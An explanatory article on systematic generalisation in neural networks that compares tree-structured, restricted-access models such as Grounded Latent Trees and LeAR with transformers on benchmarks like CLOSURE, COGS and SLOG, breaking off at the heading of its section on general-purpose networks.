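# Building hierarchical computation into neural networks: systematic generalisation and its cost in expressivity

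## What systematic generalisation asks of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network's outputs match the correct ones. When the input is a sentence, a formula or a command, the network represents each word or symbol as a list of numbers, called a vector, and combines these vectors over many steps to produce an output. Designs differ in which vectors they can combine. In the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the vector at any position in the input can be combined with the vector at any other. Another family of designs follows the grouping of words into phrases. Such a network computes a vector for "the red cube" from the vectors of those three words, then a vector for "left of the red cube" from the vectors of smaller phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence.

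Researchers who build hierarchical networks of this kind expect them to cope better with sentences that combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways. But a network that must work in this order may be unable to compute some things that a less constrained network can. Researchers disagree about how large the benefit is, how large the loss in what the network can compute is, and whether less constrained networks learn hierarchical behaviour from data alone.

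### Familiar parts in new combinations

*Systematic generalisation* is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that all occurred in training. The idea goes back to the 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind. They called human language ability systematic because the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, someone learning a language from an enormous phrase book could memorise any one entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by the structure of sentences, which have parts that fall into types. A speaker who has mastered the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase has therefore mastered every way of filling it.

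They granted that a neural network might have both abilities, but denied that anything in its architecture tied one to the other, so they thought a network with only the first would be just as natural an outcome. Much of the later argument depends on this difference between a network that happens to generalise and one whose design makes it do so.

Systematic generalisation is easy to confuse with two other abilities. The first is productivity, the ability to handle expressions of any length, including lengths beyond those in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately left productivity out of their argument because it rests on the idealisation that human competence has no upper bound, which their opponents could reject. The second is handling new words. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that systematicity concerns a language's syntax, not its vocabulary, so someone who knows what "cat" refers to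 but not "deciduous conifer" is no counterexample to it. A network that fails on a word absent from its training data has therefore not failed at systematic generalisation.

These abilities can be tested separately. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) test systematicity with pairs of words that each occur in training but never together, and whose combination is plausible given the rest of the data. They test productivity by training on shorter sequences and testing on longer ones. They also point out that any model that gets something right outside its training set must have recombined parts of some kind by some rule, so the informative question is whether those parts and rules are the ones that underlie the data.

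### Meaning as a function of parts

The usual account of why recombination works is the principle of compositionality. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, give it as a formula, which in one of its variants reads:

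μ(α(u₁, …, uₙ)) = r(α, μ(u₁), …, μ(uₙ))

Here μ assigns meanings, α is a grammatical rule that joins the expressions u₁ to uₙ into a larger one, and r is the matching operation on their meanings. In the expression 2 + 3 × 4, one rule joins "3" and "4" with a multiplication sign, and its matching operation multiplies their values to give 12. Another rule joins "2" and "3 × 4" with a plus sign, and its matching operation adds their values to give 14. A *parse tree* shows the order in which the rules apply. In this one, "3" and "4" join at a lower branch, and "2" joins them at the top.

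A *span* is any unbroken stretch of the input. The constituents, which are the units in the parse tree, are spans here, but most spans are not constituents. In 2 + 3 × 4, "2 + 3" is a span, but its value, 5, is not used in computing the answer. The same problem occurs in English. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the book fell" is a constituent of "the boy believed the book fell" but not of "the boy who put the note in the book fell", where the boy falls. Only the words outside the span distinguish the two cases.

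The formula does not specify how much the meaning of a part may depend on its context. *Localism* is the stricter requirement that each part have its meaning independently of the larger expression, so that the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. Arithmetic meets this requirement. As Hupkes and colleagues note, the value of 14 − (2 + 3) does not change when 5 replaces (2 + 3), although 5 has a different internal structure. They call the localist view of natural language highly controversial, because the meaning of a word or phrase often depends on the full sentence or a longer stretch of discourse. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that praises a pizza and then expresses hatred of the restaurant. The praise would read as approval on its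 own, but it does not in that sentence.

In a weaker, global version of the principle of compositionality, an expression's whole internal structure and the meanings of its smallest parts determine its meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl consider the weakest form of this version a poor account of what speakers do, because if the effect of a complicated structure did not follow from the effects of the simpler steps that make it up, a speaker would have to learn infinitely many structures one by one.

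Without further limits, compositionality is hardly a condition at all. In *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), Zadrozny proved that any assignment of meanings, however arbitrary, can be put in compositional form. His construction replaces each meaning with a table. The table for an expression s has one row that stores the original meaning of s, and a further row for every expression t that might follow it, which gives the new table for s and t together. Looking up t's table in s's table therefore yields the table for the pair, so the pair's new meaning is determined by the new meanings of its parts, and the original meanings can still be read from the tables. This works even for idioms, since the table for "high" can have one row for "wall" that leads to the meaning "tall wall" and another for "seas" that leads to "open water".

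Critics objected that the construction replaces the real meanings with something else and can give synonyms different tables. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that the original meanings are always recoverable, and that two expressions get different tables only if exchanging one for the other changes the meaning of some longer expression. They argue that no compositional scheme could treat such expressions alike. Logicians still disagree, and *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) describes views ranging from the claim that compositionality is always achievable to the claim that it has real empirical content.

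Zadrozny's remedy, which is to limit the operations that may combine the parts, has a practical lesson for networks. His example is ordinary numerals. If a grammar builds them by adding digits on the right, the value of the longer numeral is 10 times the old value plus the new digit, which is a simple polynomial. Zadrozny proves that if the grammar adds digits on the left instead, no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer. His grammar permits leading zeros, so "7" and "07" both have the value 7, but putting a 5 in front of them gives 57 and 507. The value of the right-hand part does not include its length, which the next step needs. Whether a compositional scheme succeeds therefore depends on what each part passes upwards and which operations are available to combine the parts.

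The same gap can exist in a neural network that works phrase by phrase. Suppose its combining step only copies the words of the two parts side by side, so that the final vector contains the whole input, and its last step looks the answer up in a stored list. As long as the vectors have room, this network follows the phrase structure exactly but does not generalise to new inputs. Several authors have therefore proposed simplicity as the missing condition. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, suggests defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) also observes that the usual definition lets any function qualify. It counts a representation as compositional to the degree that a short program can produce it from recombinable parts.

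### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a network must learn to evaluate expressions of the form a + b × c, where each letter stands for a digit from 0 to 9. There are a thousand such expressions. The network trains on nine hundred of them, and 2 + 3 × 4 is among the hundred held out. One rule that makes no errors on the training data computes the sub-expression b × c and then adds a. Another rule that makes no errors there stores the nine hundred expressions with their answers and, for any other expression, returns the answer to the most similar stored one. On 2 + 3 × 4, the first rule gives 14, but the second may give 17, the answer to 2 + 3 × 5.

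A learner must also work with the right sub-expressions. If it read 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right, it would compute (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. This rule is as hierarchical as the correct one but uses a different tree. The two rules agree exactly when a is 0 or c is 1, which holds for 190 of the thousand expressions. Training data drawn only from those 190 would give a learner no reason to prefer the correct tree.

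A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learner has one, because the data alone do not determine which rule it learns. The bias can come from the architecture, the training procedure or the random initial values of the weights. *Expressivity* is the range of functions that a network can represent with some setting of its weights. A network may be able to represent the correct rule and still never learn it, because training settles on another rule that fits. Reducing expressivity can act as a helpful bias by preventing the network from storing the training examples as a list, but it can also remove the function that the task requires.

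Whether a test can show that a network generalises systematically depends on how the experimenter divides the data. If training and test items are drawn at random from the same pool, nearly every test item has close relatives in the training set, and a network can score well by rough interpolation between them. A *compositional split* divides the data so that the test set contains combinations or structures that the training set lacks. For example, the experimenter could hold back every arithmetic expression that contains 3 × 4 while keeping plenty with 3 × 5 and 6 × 4 in the training set.

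### What a representation may depend on

A transformer builds its vectors by *attention*. At each layer, the network computes a score sᵢⱼ for every pair of positions i and j, turns the scores into weights, and replaces the vector at position i by a weighted sum:

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V hⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

V is a matrix of learned weights. (Actual transformers run several such sums side by side and add further processing, which makes no difference here.) An exponential is never zero, so every position contributes to every other. After one layer, the vector at "3" in 2 + 3 × 4 depends on the 2 and the 4. In models that generate text from left to right, the sum covers only the position itself and those before it, so the vector depends on everything up to that point. A representation of a word or span that depends on the whole input in this way is a *contextualised representation*,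 and a network whose design does not limit attention by phrase structure is an *unrestricted network*.

Under *restricted access*, by contrast, the representation of a span may depend only on what lies inside that span. This is localism turned into a rule of construction. The simplest version has a *composition function*, a learned function that turns the representations of two parts into the representation of the whole. Lewis (2019), in *Compositionality for Recursive Neural Networks*, gives the standard form:

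p = f(M[v₁; v₂])

The network stacks the vectors v₁ and v₂ of the two parts, multiplies the stack by a matrix M of learned weights, and passes the result through a squashing function f such as tanh. The output p has the same length as each input vector, so the network can use it as a part of something larger. For "dragons breathe fire" it first combines "breathe" with "fire", and then "dragons" with the result, using the same M both times. Early networks of this sort had to be given a parse tree. Later ones infer a *latent tree* over the input without examples of correct trees, which, as Hupkes and colleagues remark, often takes a lot of computation.

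Changing a word outside a span leaves the span's vector unchanged under restricted access, but generally changes it in a transformer. With restricted access, the vector for "3 × 4" is identical in 2 + 3 × 4 and 9 + 3 × 4, so whatever the network learns about the product in one expression carries over to the other. In a transformer, this transfer depends on training having made the difference between the two vectors harmless. The drawback of restricted access is that a span's vector can't reflect its context. The vector for "2 + 3" is the same whether or not "× 4" comes next, and the vector for "bank" is the same beside "river" as beside "loan". The network can choose between readings only when it processes a larger span, and the smaller span's vector must have kept the information needed for that choice.

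Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, suggest that contextualisation may be one reason networks fail on new combinations. When every vector can depend on the entire input, they argue, a network can collapse several reasoning steps into one and rely on shortcuts. Their model, Grounded Latent Trees, computes a vector for every span from shorter spans alone. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a hypothesis. A transformer's attention weights can also come close enough to zero for it to approximate a phrase-by-phrase computation, though nothing in its design forces it to. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, describe both kinds of network in one framework, using a graph of which vectors feed into which and a measure of that graph's complexity.

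### The tests

Five datasets recur in the experiments. SCAN, by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, consists of short artificial commands, such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. One of its splits is random, and another tests on longer action sequences than those in training. In a third, a word such as "jump" appears almost only by itself in training but inside longer commands at test. A follow-up added tests of combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right".

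In CFQ, by Keysers and colleagues, the network translates English questions into database queries. The dataset's splits come from a general method that keeps the distribution of atoms (the words and elementary rules) nearly the same in training and test, while making the distribution of their compounds as different as possible. In COGS, by Kim and Linzen, the network maps sentences from a fragment of English to formal representations of their meaning. Many of the test items put a familiar word into a grammatical role that it never had in training, such as a noun that appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Others nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence, so COGS measures productivity as well as systematicity, and scores averaged over the whole test set mix the two.

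CLEVR pairs computer-generated images of simple objects with questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether any cyan sphere is made of the same material as the green one. By 2018, networks answered 97 to 99% of its questions correctly. In 2019, Bahdanau and colleagues introduced CLOSURE, which keeps CLEVR's images and vocabulary but changes the structure of the questions. Every model they tested failed on a large fraction of the new questions.

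All five are entirely or almost entirely artificial, so the experimenter knows which combinations the training data lacked. This also makes them somewhat less realistic, and SCAN, CLEVR and CLOSURE in particular contain little of the context-dependence that makes localism doubtful for ordinary language. Scores on them have also changed over time. The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested in 2018, which read the input one word at a time, were almost perfect on SCAN's random split and very poor on the other two. Ram and colleagues cite work in which transformers struggle on compositional tasks and other work, from 2021 onwards, in which they succeed.

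Researchers take three approaches to design. Some build the hierarchy in, so that a span's vector cannot depend on anything outside the span, and accept the loss of expressivity to gain a bias towards hierarchy. Others keep the network general and rely on data, scale and training to produce hierarchical computation when a task needs it. Others restrict the network only partly. One way to do this is *masking*, which blocks attention to chosen positions, such as the words inside a phrase that the network has already summarised.

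## The case for building hierarchy into the network

Researchers who build hierarchy into the network argue that unrestricted networks score poorly on compositional splits because they can fit the training data in many ways, most of which do not involve working out the parts of a question and combining the results. They therefore design networks that make most of those ways impossible.

### The shortcut argument

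Bogin and colleagues give the argument in a few lines, as the motivation for their model. With its assumptions written out, it has six steps:

1. In these tasks, the correct answer to a question follows from the meanings of its parts, combined in the order that the phrase structure fixes.
2. A network handles new combinations reliably only if it computes answers in that way, with each step working the same wherever it occurs.
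3. When every vector can depend on the whole input, a network can fit the training data without computing the steps. It can merge several of them into one, or use a regularity that holds only among the training questions.
4. Such a shortcut and the stepwise rule give the same answers on the training data, so training has no reason to prefer the rule and often ends in a shortcut.
5. If the vector for a span can depend only on the words inside it, the network cannot represent most of these shortcuts, because the vectors for the parts have to be useful without the rest of the question.
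6. A network with restricted access will therefore learn the stepwise rule more often, and do better on new combinations.

The first step is safe for arithmetic and for CLEVR's artificial questions, but much less safe for ordinary language, where context changes what a phrase means. The fifth step needs an extra condition, because a network that only copies words upwards also satisfies the restriction. Bogin and colleagues therefore also limit the operation that joins two parts, so that it is flexible enough for many kinds of phrase but too weak to answer a question in a single application.

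The case for hierarchy depends mostly on the claim that training often ends in a shortcut, which only experiments can support. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that makes the shortcut easy to see. Each image contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, training covers only 144 of them, because each character on the left of a question has a single partner on the right. If A always comes with B, a network never has to treat B as a separate word. The test consists of the other 4,896 questions.

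The researchers built some of their networks from three small networks, called modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree version, one module processes the image for the first character, another processes it for the second, and the module for the relation receives only their outputs. In the chain version, the image goes through the three modules one after another. The tree version answered the unseen questions almost perfectly, while the chain version did barely better than guessing, although it learned all the questions easily when training included them.

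Two general designs had error rates in between. MAC, which attends to some of the question's words and some part of the image at each of a series of steps, made 13.7% errors on average. FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the layers of an image-processing network, made 34.7%. In 3 of 15 runs, however, MAC made only about 0.5% errors. MAC could therefore represent a rule that covers the unseen pairs, but training usually failed to find it, as expected from the fourth step of the argument.

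Bahdanau and colleagues also let training choose between the tree and the chain. On the hardest version, when the tree started with a probability of 10%, the network kept the chain and made 32% or 48% errors, depending on the type of module. When the tree started at 90%, the network kept the tree, and errors fell below half a percent. This favours building the structure in over relying on training to find it. But somebody then has to know the right tree for each question, which is easy for three-word questions and hard for most others.

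### How Grounded Latent Trees works

The model of Bogin and colleagues needs no such knowledge. Its design specifies only that every span longer than one word gets its meaning from two shorter spans inside it. The model learns from the answers where to divide each span.

The task is to answer a question about an image. For every span of the question, the model computes a vector, as in other networks, and a *denotation*. The denotation is the set of objects in the image that the span refers to, expressed as one probability per object. For "red cube", a good denotation has values near 1 for the red cubes and near 0 for everything else.

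The computation starts with single words. Each word takes its vector from a learned table, so "red" begins with the same vector in every question. An object detector has already found the objects in the image and supplied a vector for each of them. The model then links the word to the objects, a step called *grounding*. The probability that a word with vector h refers to object o is

d(o) = σ(h · vₒ)

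where vₒ is the object's vector, the dot product h · vₒ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Longer spans follow in order of length. The procedure is a neural version of CKY, a parsing algorithm named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. CKY fills in a table, the *chart*, with one cell for every span. When it reaches a span of five words, the cells for all shorter spans are already full, so it can build the new cell from them. A five-word span has four *split points*, places where it can divide into a left part and a right part.

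For each split point k, the model combines the vectors of the two parts with a composition function:

ĥₖ = β₁ W₁ h_left + β₂ W₂ h_right

hₖ = ĥₖ + FF(ĥₖ)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and FF is another learned layer. β₁ and β₂ add up to 1 and depend on the two vectors, so the model can give one part much more weight than the other. The model uses the same function for spans of every length. The function takes only the two vectors as input, not the other words of the question or the image.

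The model then has one candidate vector for each split point and no information about which split is correct. It gives each candidate a score, the dot product of hₖ with a learned vector s, and turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, the same operation that produces attention weights in a transformer:

αₖ = exp(s · hₖ) / Σₘ exp(s · hₘ)

The vector of the span is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities:

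h = Σₖ αₖ hₖ

The average matters because the standard training method, gradient descent, follows small improvements. If the model picked one split outright, a small change in the weights would usually leave the output the same and occasionally change it abruptly, so there would be no small improvements to follow. With the average, every possible tree contributes to the answer in proportion to its probability, and training can shift those probabilities gradually.

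The denotation of the span comes next. The model first averages the denotations of the left parts over all split points, using the same probabilities αₖ, and does the same for the right parts. It then passes the two averages to four modules:

- *Skip* keeps the denotation of one side, or a weighted mixture of the two. In "there is a red cube", the words "there is a" refer to no object, so the denotation of "red cube" should pass through unchanged.
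- *Intersection* takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each object. Red things and cubes become red cubes.
- *Union* takes the larger of the two, which suits phrases with "or".
- *Visual* is the only module that uses the object vectors. It handles relations such as "left of the red sphere". It averages the vectors of the objects that the right-hand part refers to, and uses the result to score every object in the image.

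The span's denotation is the average of the four modules' outputs, weighted by a second softmax computed from the span's vector. When the chart is complete, the model computes a probability for every possible answer from the vector of the whole question and the sum of the object vectors weighted by the question's denotation.

Training raises the probability of the correct answer without giving the model correct trees, correct denotations for phrases or labels for the right modules. The model can learn to treat "the red sphere" as a unit only because doing so leads to correct answers more often. Only the object detector had richer training data, from annotated scenes for 5,000 CLEVR images.

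The restriction has two exceptions. In questions such as "there is a red sphere; what is its material?", the meaning of "its" lies outside the word's span, so Bogin and colleagues added a rule that lets a word in the second sentence take the denotation of the first. The last step can also use the vector for the whole question, so when the denotations do not suit a question, the model can compute the answer from this vector, as an unrestricted network would.

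### An idealised chart for 2 + 3 × 4

Arithmetic has no image, so the model computes only the vectors and classifies the last one as an answer from 0 to 100. The expression 2 + 3 × 4 has five symbols and therefore fifteen spans. In a trained model the vectors would be long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. The table shows what each would represent if training had gone perfectly.

| Length | Span | Ideal content of its vector |
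|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, +, 3, ×, 4 | the number or operator itself |
| 2 | 2 + | add 2 to what follows |
| 2 | + 3 | add 3 to what comes before |
| 2 | 3 × | multiply what follows by 3 |
| 2 | × 4 | multiply what comes before by 4 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 | 5, the result of an addition |
| 3 | + 3 × | unfinished |
| 3 | 3 × 4 | 12, the result of a multiplication |
| 4 | 2 + 3 × | unfinished |
| 4 | + 3 × 4 | add 12 to what comes before |
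| 5 | 2 + 3 × 4 | 14 |

The last cell has four split points. Suppose that two of them, after the 2 and before the 4, have scores so low that they can be ignored. The split after the plus sign joins "2 +" with "3 × 4" and gives 14. The split before the multiplication sign joins "2 + 3" with "× 4" and gives 20. If the first has a score of 2 and the second a score of 0, the softmax gives

e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12.

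The vector for the whole expression is then 0.88 times the vector for 14 plus 0.12 times the vector for 20, and the final classifier picks the best match, 14. Training on the correct answer, 14, raises the first score and lowers the second, which moves the probabilities closer to 1 and 0.

The example also shows that a model can learn operator precedence under restricted access, provided that each span's vector holds more than the span's value. The score of a split depends only on the candidate vector, which in turn depends only on the vectors of the two parts. If the vector for "2 + 3" contained just the number 5, the model could not distinguish joining it with "× 4" from the correct expression 5 × 4, and so could not give it a low score. The vector has to record that the 5 came from an addition.

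### Results on arithmetic and CLOSURE

Bogin and colleagues tested this ability on sequences of numbers joined by plus and multiplication signs. They compared their model with a standard transformer that had to produce the answer without writing down intermediate steps. The test had three versions. In the easy version, training expressions had up to eight numbers and test expressions had exactly eight. Both could contain any mixture of operators, but no test expression appeared in training. In the second version, the researchers fixed the operator at three of the seven positions throughout training, for example always using a plus sign in the fourth position, and the test expressions had the other operator at all three. In the third version, the models trained on expressions of up to eight numbers and were tested on expressions of ten.

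| Model | Easy | Unseen operators in three positions | Longer expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Latent Trees | 99.9% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 2.9% | 10.4% |

Both models trained on a stream of 300 million expressions, so a shortage of data does not explain the transformer's failure. With 101 possible answers, its 2.9% is not far above random guessing. Whatever it learned about operators was evidently tied to their positions. In Grounded Latent Trees, a span's vector does not depend on the span's position, so the model could not learn to tie operators to positions within the smaller spans. Its accuracy fell on longer expressions mostly because it keeps separate scaling parameters for each span length. Without them it scored 99%.

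Arithmetic suits a model of this kind unusually well because it meets the requirement of localism. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) is a harder test. CLEVR's questions pick out objects by position ("left of the cube") or by a shared property ("the same size as the cube"), but some kinds of question, such as those that compare two objects, only ever use position. CLOSURE's seven templates use shared properties in those places instead, and the closest CLEVR questions provide a baseline for each. MAC lost between 15% and 35% of its baseline accuracy on six of the seven.

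Bogin and colleagues trained on CLEVR alone and tested on both datasets. Some of the competing models rely on *programs*, lists of elementary operations that give the answer when run on the scene.

| Model | CLEVR | CLOSURE | Use of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Latent Trees | 99.1% | 96.1% | none |
| MAC | 98.5% | 72.4% | none |
| FiLM | 97.0% | 60.1% | none |
| NS-VQA | 100% | 77.2% | in training |
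| Vector-NMN, generated programs | 98.0% | 71.3% | in training |
| Vector-NMN, correct programs | 98.0% | 94.4% | in training and at test |

All six models score within three points of each other on CLEVR, and nobody could have predicted from those scores which would do well on CLOSURE. On CLOSURE, Grounded Latent Trees outperformed even the module network that received the correct program for each test question. One template was ambiguous, because "the same size as the purple cube" could describe either of two objects. Bogin and colleagues accepted either reading as long as a model used it consistently, and retested MAC and FiLM on the same terms.

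The program-based models are hierarchical too, but Bahdanau and colleagues traced much of their failure to the component that translates the question into a program, which was an ordinary, unrestricted network. NS-VQA runs its programs by fixed rules, so this translation is the only part it learns from questions, yet it fell to 33% on one template.

The rest of the loss depended on how much information the modules could pass to each other. An older module network, which passes a large three-dimensional array between modules, got 44.8% on one template even with the correct programs. Vector-NMN, which passes a single vector, got 91.5%. So a tree-shaped computation is not enough if the channel between the steps is wide, which supports the concern of Bogin and colleagues about what the joining operation can do. Splitting a network into more specialised parts does not guarantee systematic generalisation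 either. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports that a Vector-NMN with separate image-processing parts for different sub-tasks got 70.3% on the same template.

The advantage of built-in hierarchy shrinks quickly once the training data contain even a few examples of the new combinations. With 36 examples of each CLOSURE template added to the CLEVR data, MAC rose to 90.2% and Grounded Latent Trees to 97.4%. The argument for restricting the network is therefore strongest when nobody knows in advance which combinations will come up. When Bogin and colleagues removed one part of their model at a time, they found that the restricted view explained only some of its 24-point lead. MAC did better than Grounded Latent Trees on questions written by people.

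Bogin and colleagues claim as a further benefit that people can inspect the model's trees. The trees included 81.6% of the phrases that any valid analysis of the CLOSURE questions must contain. Most of the rest appeared with an extra word attached, as in "any tiny green objects". In a small study with 20 participants, those who saw the tree and its denotations were right 82.5% of the time when predicting whether the model had answered a CLOSURE question correctly. Those who saw only the question, the image and the correct answer were right 58.1% of the time.

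### Parsers that compose meanings from spans

Further evidence comes from *semantic parsing*, the translation of sentences into programs, database queries or logical formulas. The usual method is a *sequence-to-sequence* model, which reads the sentence and writes the output one symbol at a time. In *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, Herzig and Berant (2020) attribute its poor generalisation to the loose link between sentence and output. Attention connects each output symbol to the input words only softly, and no part of the output is tied to a particular phrase.

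Their parser makes that tie explicit. It assigns every span a category, which can be a constant, such as a particular state or the relation "borders"; *join*, for spans whose meaning comes from joining two parts; or empty, for spans such as "what is the" that add nothing. CKY then finds the tree with the highest total score, and fixed rules compute the program from the bottom up. The training data contain correct programs but no trees, so at each training step the parser searches for its highest-scoring tree that yields the correct program and trains on that tree as though it were the right one.

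On the version of CLOSURE that replaces each image with a written description of the scene, the parser scored 98.8% after training on 10,000 questions, while the other models scored 51% to 64% after training on 695,000. GeoQuery has the advantage that its 880 questions about American geography were not written by a generator. On test programs with structures absent from training, the parser scored 82.2% and the best sequence-to-sequence model, BART, scored 67.0%. On a test made up of the longest programs, the parser scored 63.6% and the best competitor 26.1%. On a random split they scored about the same, with 86.1% for the parser and 87.1% for the best competitor.

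Part of this lead came from a small dictionary in which Herzig and Berant listed, by hand, up to two example phrases for each constant. Without it, the parser's score on new structures fell to 65.9%, slightly below BART's, but on the longest programs the parser still led, with 41.4%. Its advantage on real questions is therefore solid for longer programs but uncertain for new structures.

This parser's word vectors also come from BERT, a pretrained transformer, so they are contextualised, and only the composition of the program follows the tree. Its success suggests that contextualised representations don't always lead to shortcuts, and that it may be enough to force the output to be a composition of smaller outputs.

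LeAR, introduced in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021), is closer to restricted access. Its design follows the formula for compositionality. The Composer builds a latent tree by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring spans with the highest score. At certain nodes it replaces the vector of the merged span with one of two or three abstract symbols and passes only that symbol upwards, so the next step can receive the same input for a long noun phrase as for a single name. The Interpreter assigns an operation to each node. It may use the context for single words, because "editor" can mean a relation in one question and a property in another, but for larger nodes it may use only what lies inside the span.

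LeAR scored 90.9% on CFQ's compositional splits, compared with 67.3% for the previous best model, 42.1% for a modified version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and 17.9% for a standard transformer. Liu and colleagues then tested the design choices separately. When they added a layer that mixed information from the whole sentence into the word vectors before the tree was built, the score fell to 87.9%. When they stopped computing the span vectors through the tree but kept the rest of the model, it fell to 30.4%. On CFQ, composing along a tree contributed far more than keeping sentence context out of the word vectors.

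LeAR learns its trees, but people have to write a new list of possible operations for each task. It also needs the words to match the pieces of meaning. Liu and colleagues give "Obama's brother" as an example of a mismatch, because the single word "brother" expresses two pieces of the formal meaning, "sibling" and "male".

### Tree-based parsers on COGS and SLOG

Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) make the most systematic comparison of the two families in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, using COGS. To find out whether LeAR's lead was peculiar to LeAR, they adapted a second tree-based system, the AM parser. The AM parser predicts a small graph fragment for each word and a tree that connects the words. Fixed operations then assemble the fragments into the meaning of the sentence.

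They also separated the 21 kinds of test in COGS. Sixteen mostly require putting a familiar word into a familiar sentence pattern, and two involve proper names as objects. The other three require new sentence structures. In one, phrases such as "on the table" describe only objects in training and only subjects in the test. In the other two, the test sentences nest prepositional phrases ("a ball in a bowl on the table") or clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") 3 to 12 levels deep, compared with at most two in training.

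| Model | 16 word-level tests | Phrase moves to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | All 21 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeAR | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| AM parser with BERT | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| BART | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 83% |
| BART with correct parse trees in the input | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 86% |
| Best sequence-to-sequence model to date (2021) | 100% | 0% | 12% | 39% | 89% |

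A sequence-to-sequence model can score 89% overall on COGS while failing almost completely on the structural tests, because these make up only three of the 21 tests. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", for example, BART produced a formula in which the baby screamed the tray. It had reused the pattern of a sentence with an object, although "scream" does not take one.

To test whether the logical formulas were the obstacle, Weißenhorn and colleagues had BART produce parse trees instead. It got 1%, 4% and 8% on the three structural tests, while a parser that builds trees explicitly got 84%, 95% and 98%. Giving BART the correct parse tree as part of its input did not help with new structures either. An unrestricted network can evidently be given the hierarchy and still not use it, which is the study's best evidence for building the hierarchy into the computation itself.

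The AM parser's success depended partly on tuning, however. It scored only 41% on nested prepositional phrases until the researchers gave it the distance between words as an extra input. They had guessed that this would help it learn that such phrases always attach to the nearest noun in COGS. To reach 98%, it also needed a larger training set, with 100 examples of each critical word instead of one.

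*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) points out, however, that the transformers in the original COGS experiments had only two encoder and two decoder layers, and that a network may need at least as many layers as there are steps to compute. Their limited depth may well explain those early scores, but it explains less completely why BART, a larger pretrained model, failed the same three tests.

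SLOG, a later benchmark, tests 17 kinds of new structure, including relative clauses in new positions and new forms of question. In 2023, T5 scored 40.6% on it, LLaMA 40.1% and the AM parser 70.8%. On sentences with clauses nested in the middle of other clauses at least five levels deep, T5 and LLaMA scored 0% and the AM parser 99.5%. Language models in 2026 are far more capable than T5 and LLaMA, so these figures are weak evidence about today's general-purpose networks.

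Tree-based parsers have also improved. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaced the AM parser's operations, which ignore word order, with types that specify which side of a word its argument must be on. A transitive verb, for example, needs one noun phrase on its right and another on its left. A small learned layer on top of BERT predicts each word's type, and CKY combines the types using fixed rules. This parser scored 75.9%, and 90.7% with a stronger pretrained encoder in place of BERT. The gain over the AM parser was largest where a phrase moves to a new position, which is consistent with direction being what the AM parser lacked, but the two systems also differ in other ways. The list of types is handmade, and four of them exist only to cover the relative clauses and questions in SLOG.

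In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), the same author tried to do without fixed rules and came closer to restricted access. BERT reads the sentence, but the system then reduces each word's vector to one of 32 codes, which discards most of the information about the rest of the sentence. Each position then repeatedly updates its state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, using one learned rule shared by all positions. The training targets for this process came from parses of the correct meanings. The system scored 67.3% overall and 100% on 11 of the 17 kinds of structure, including all six that test deep nesting.

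When Wei sorted the test sentences in two of the categories with intermediate scores by grammatical structure, the system got either all or none of the sentences with each structure right. It correctly handled every question like "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", in which the verb takes the same type as in a statement, but none like "What did a mouse award to a girl?", in which the verb isn't followed by its object and needs a different type.

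## The case for general-purpose networks

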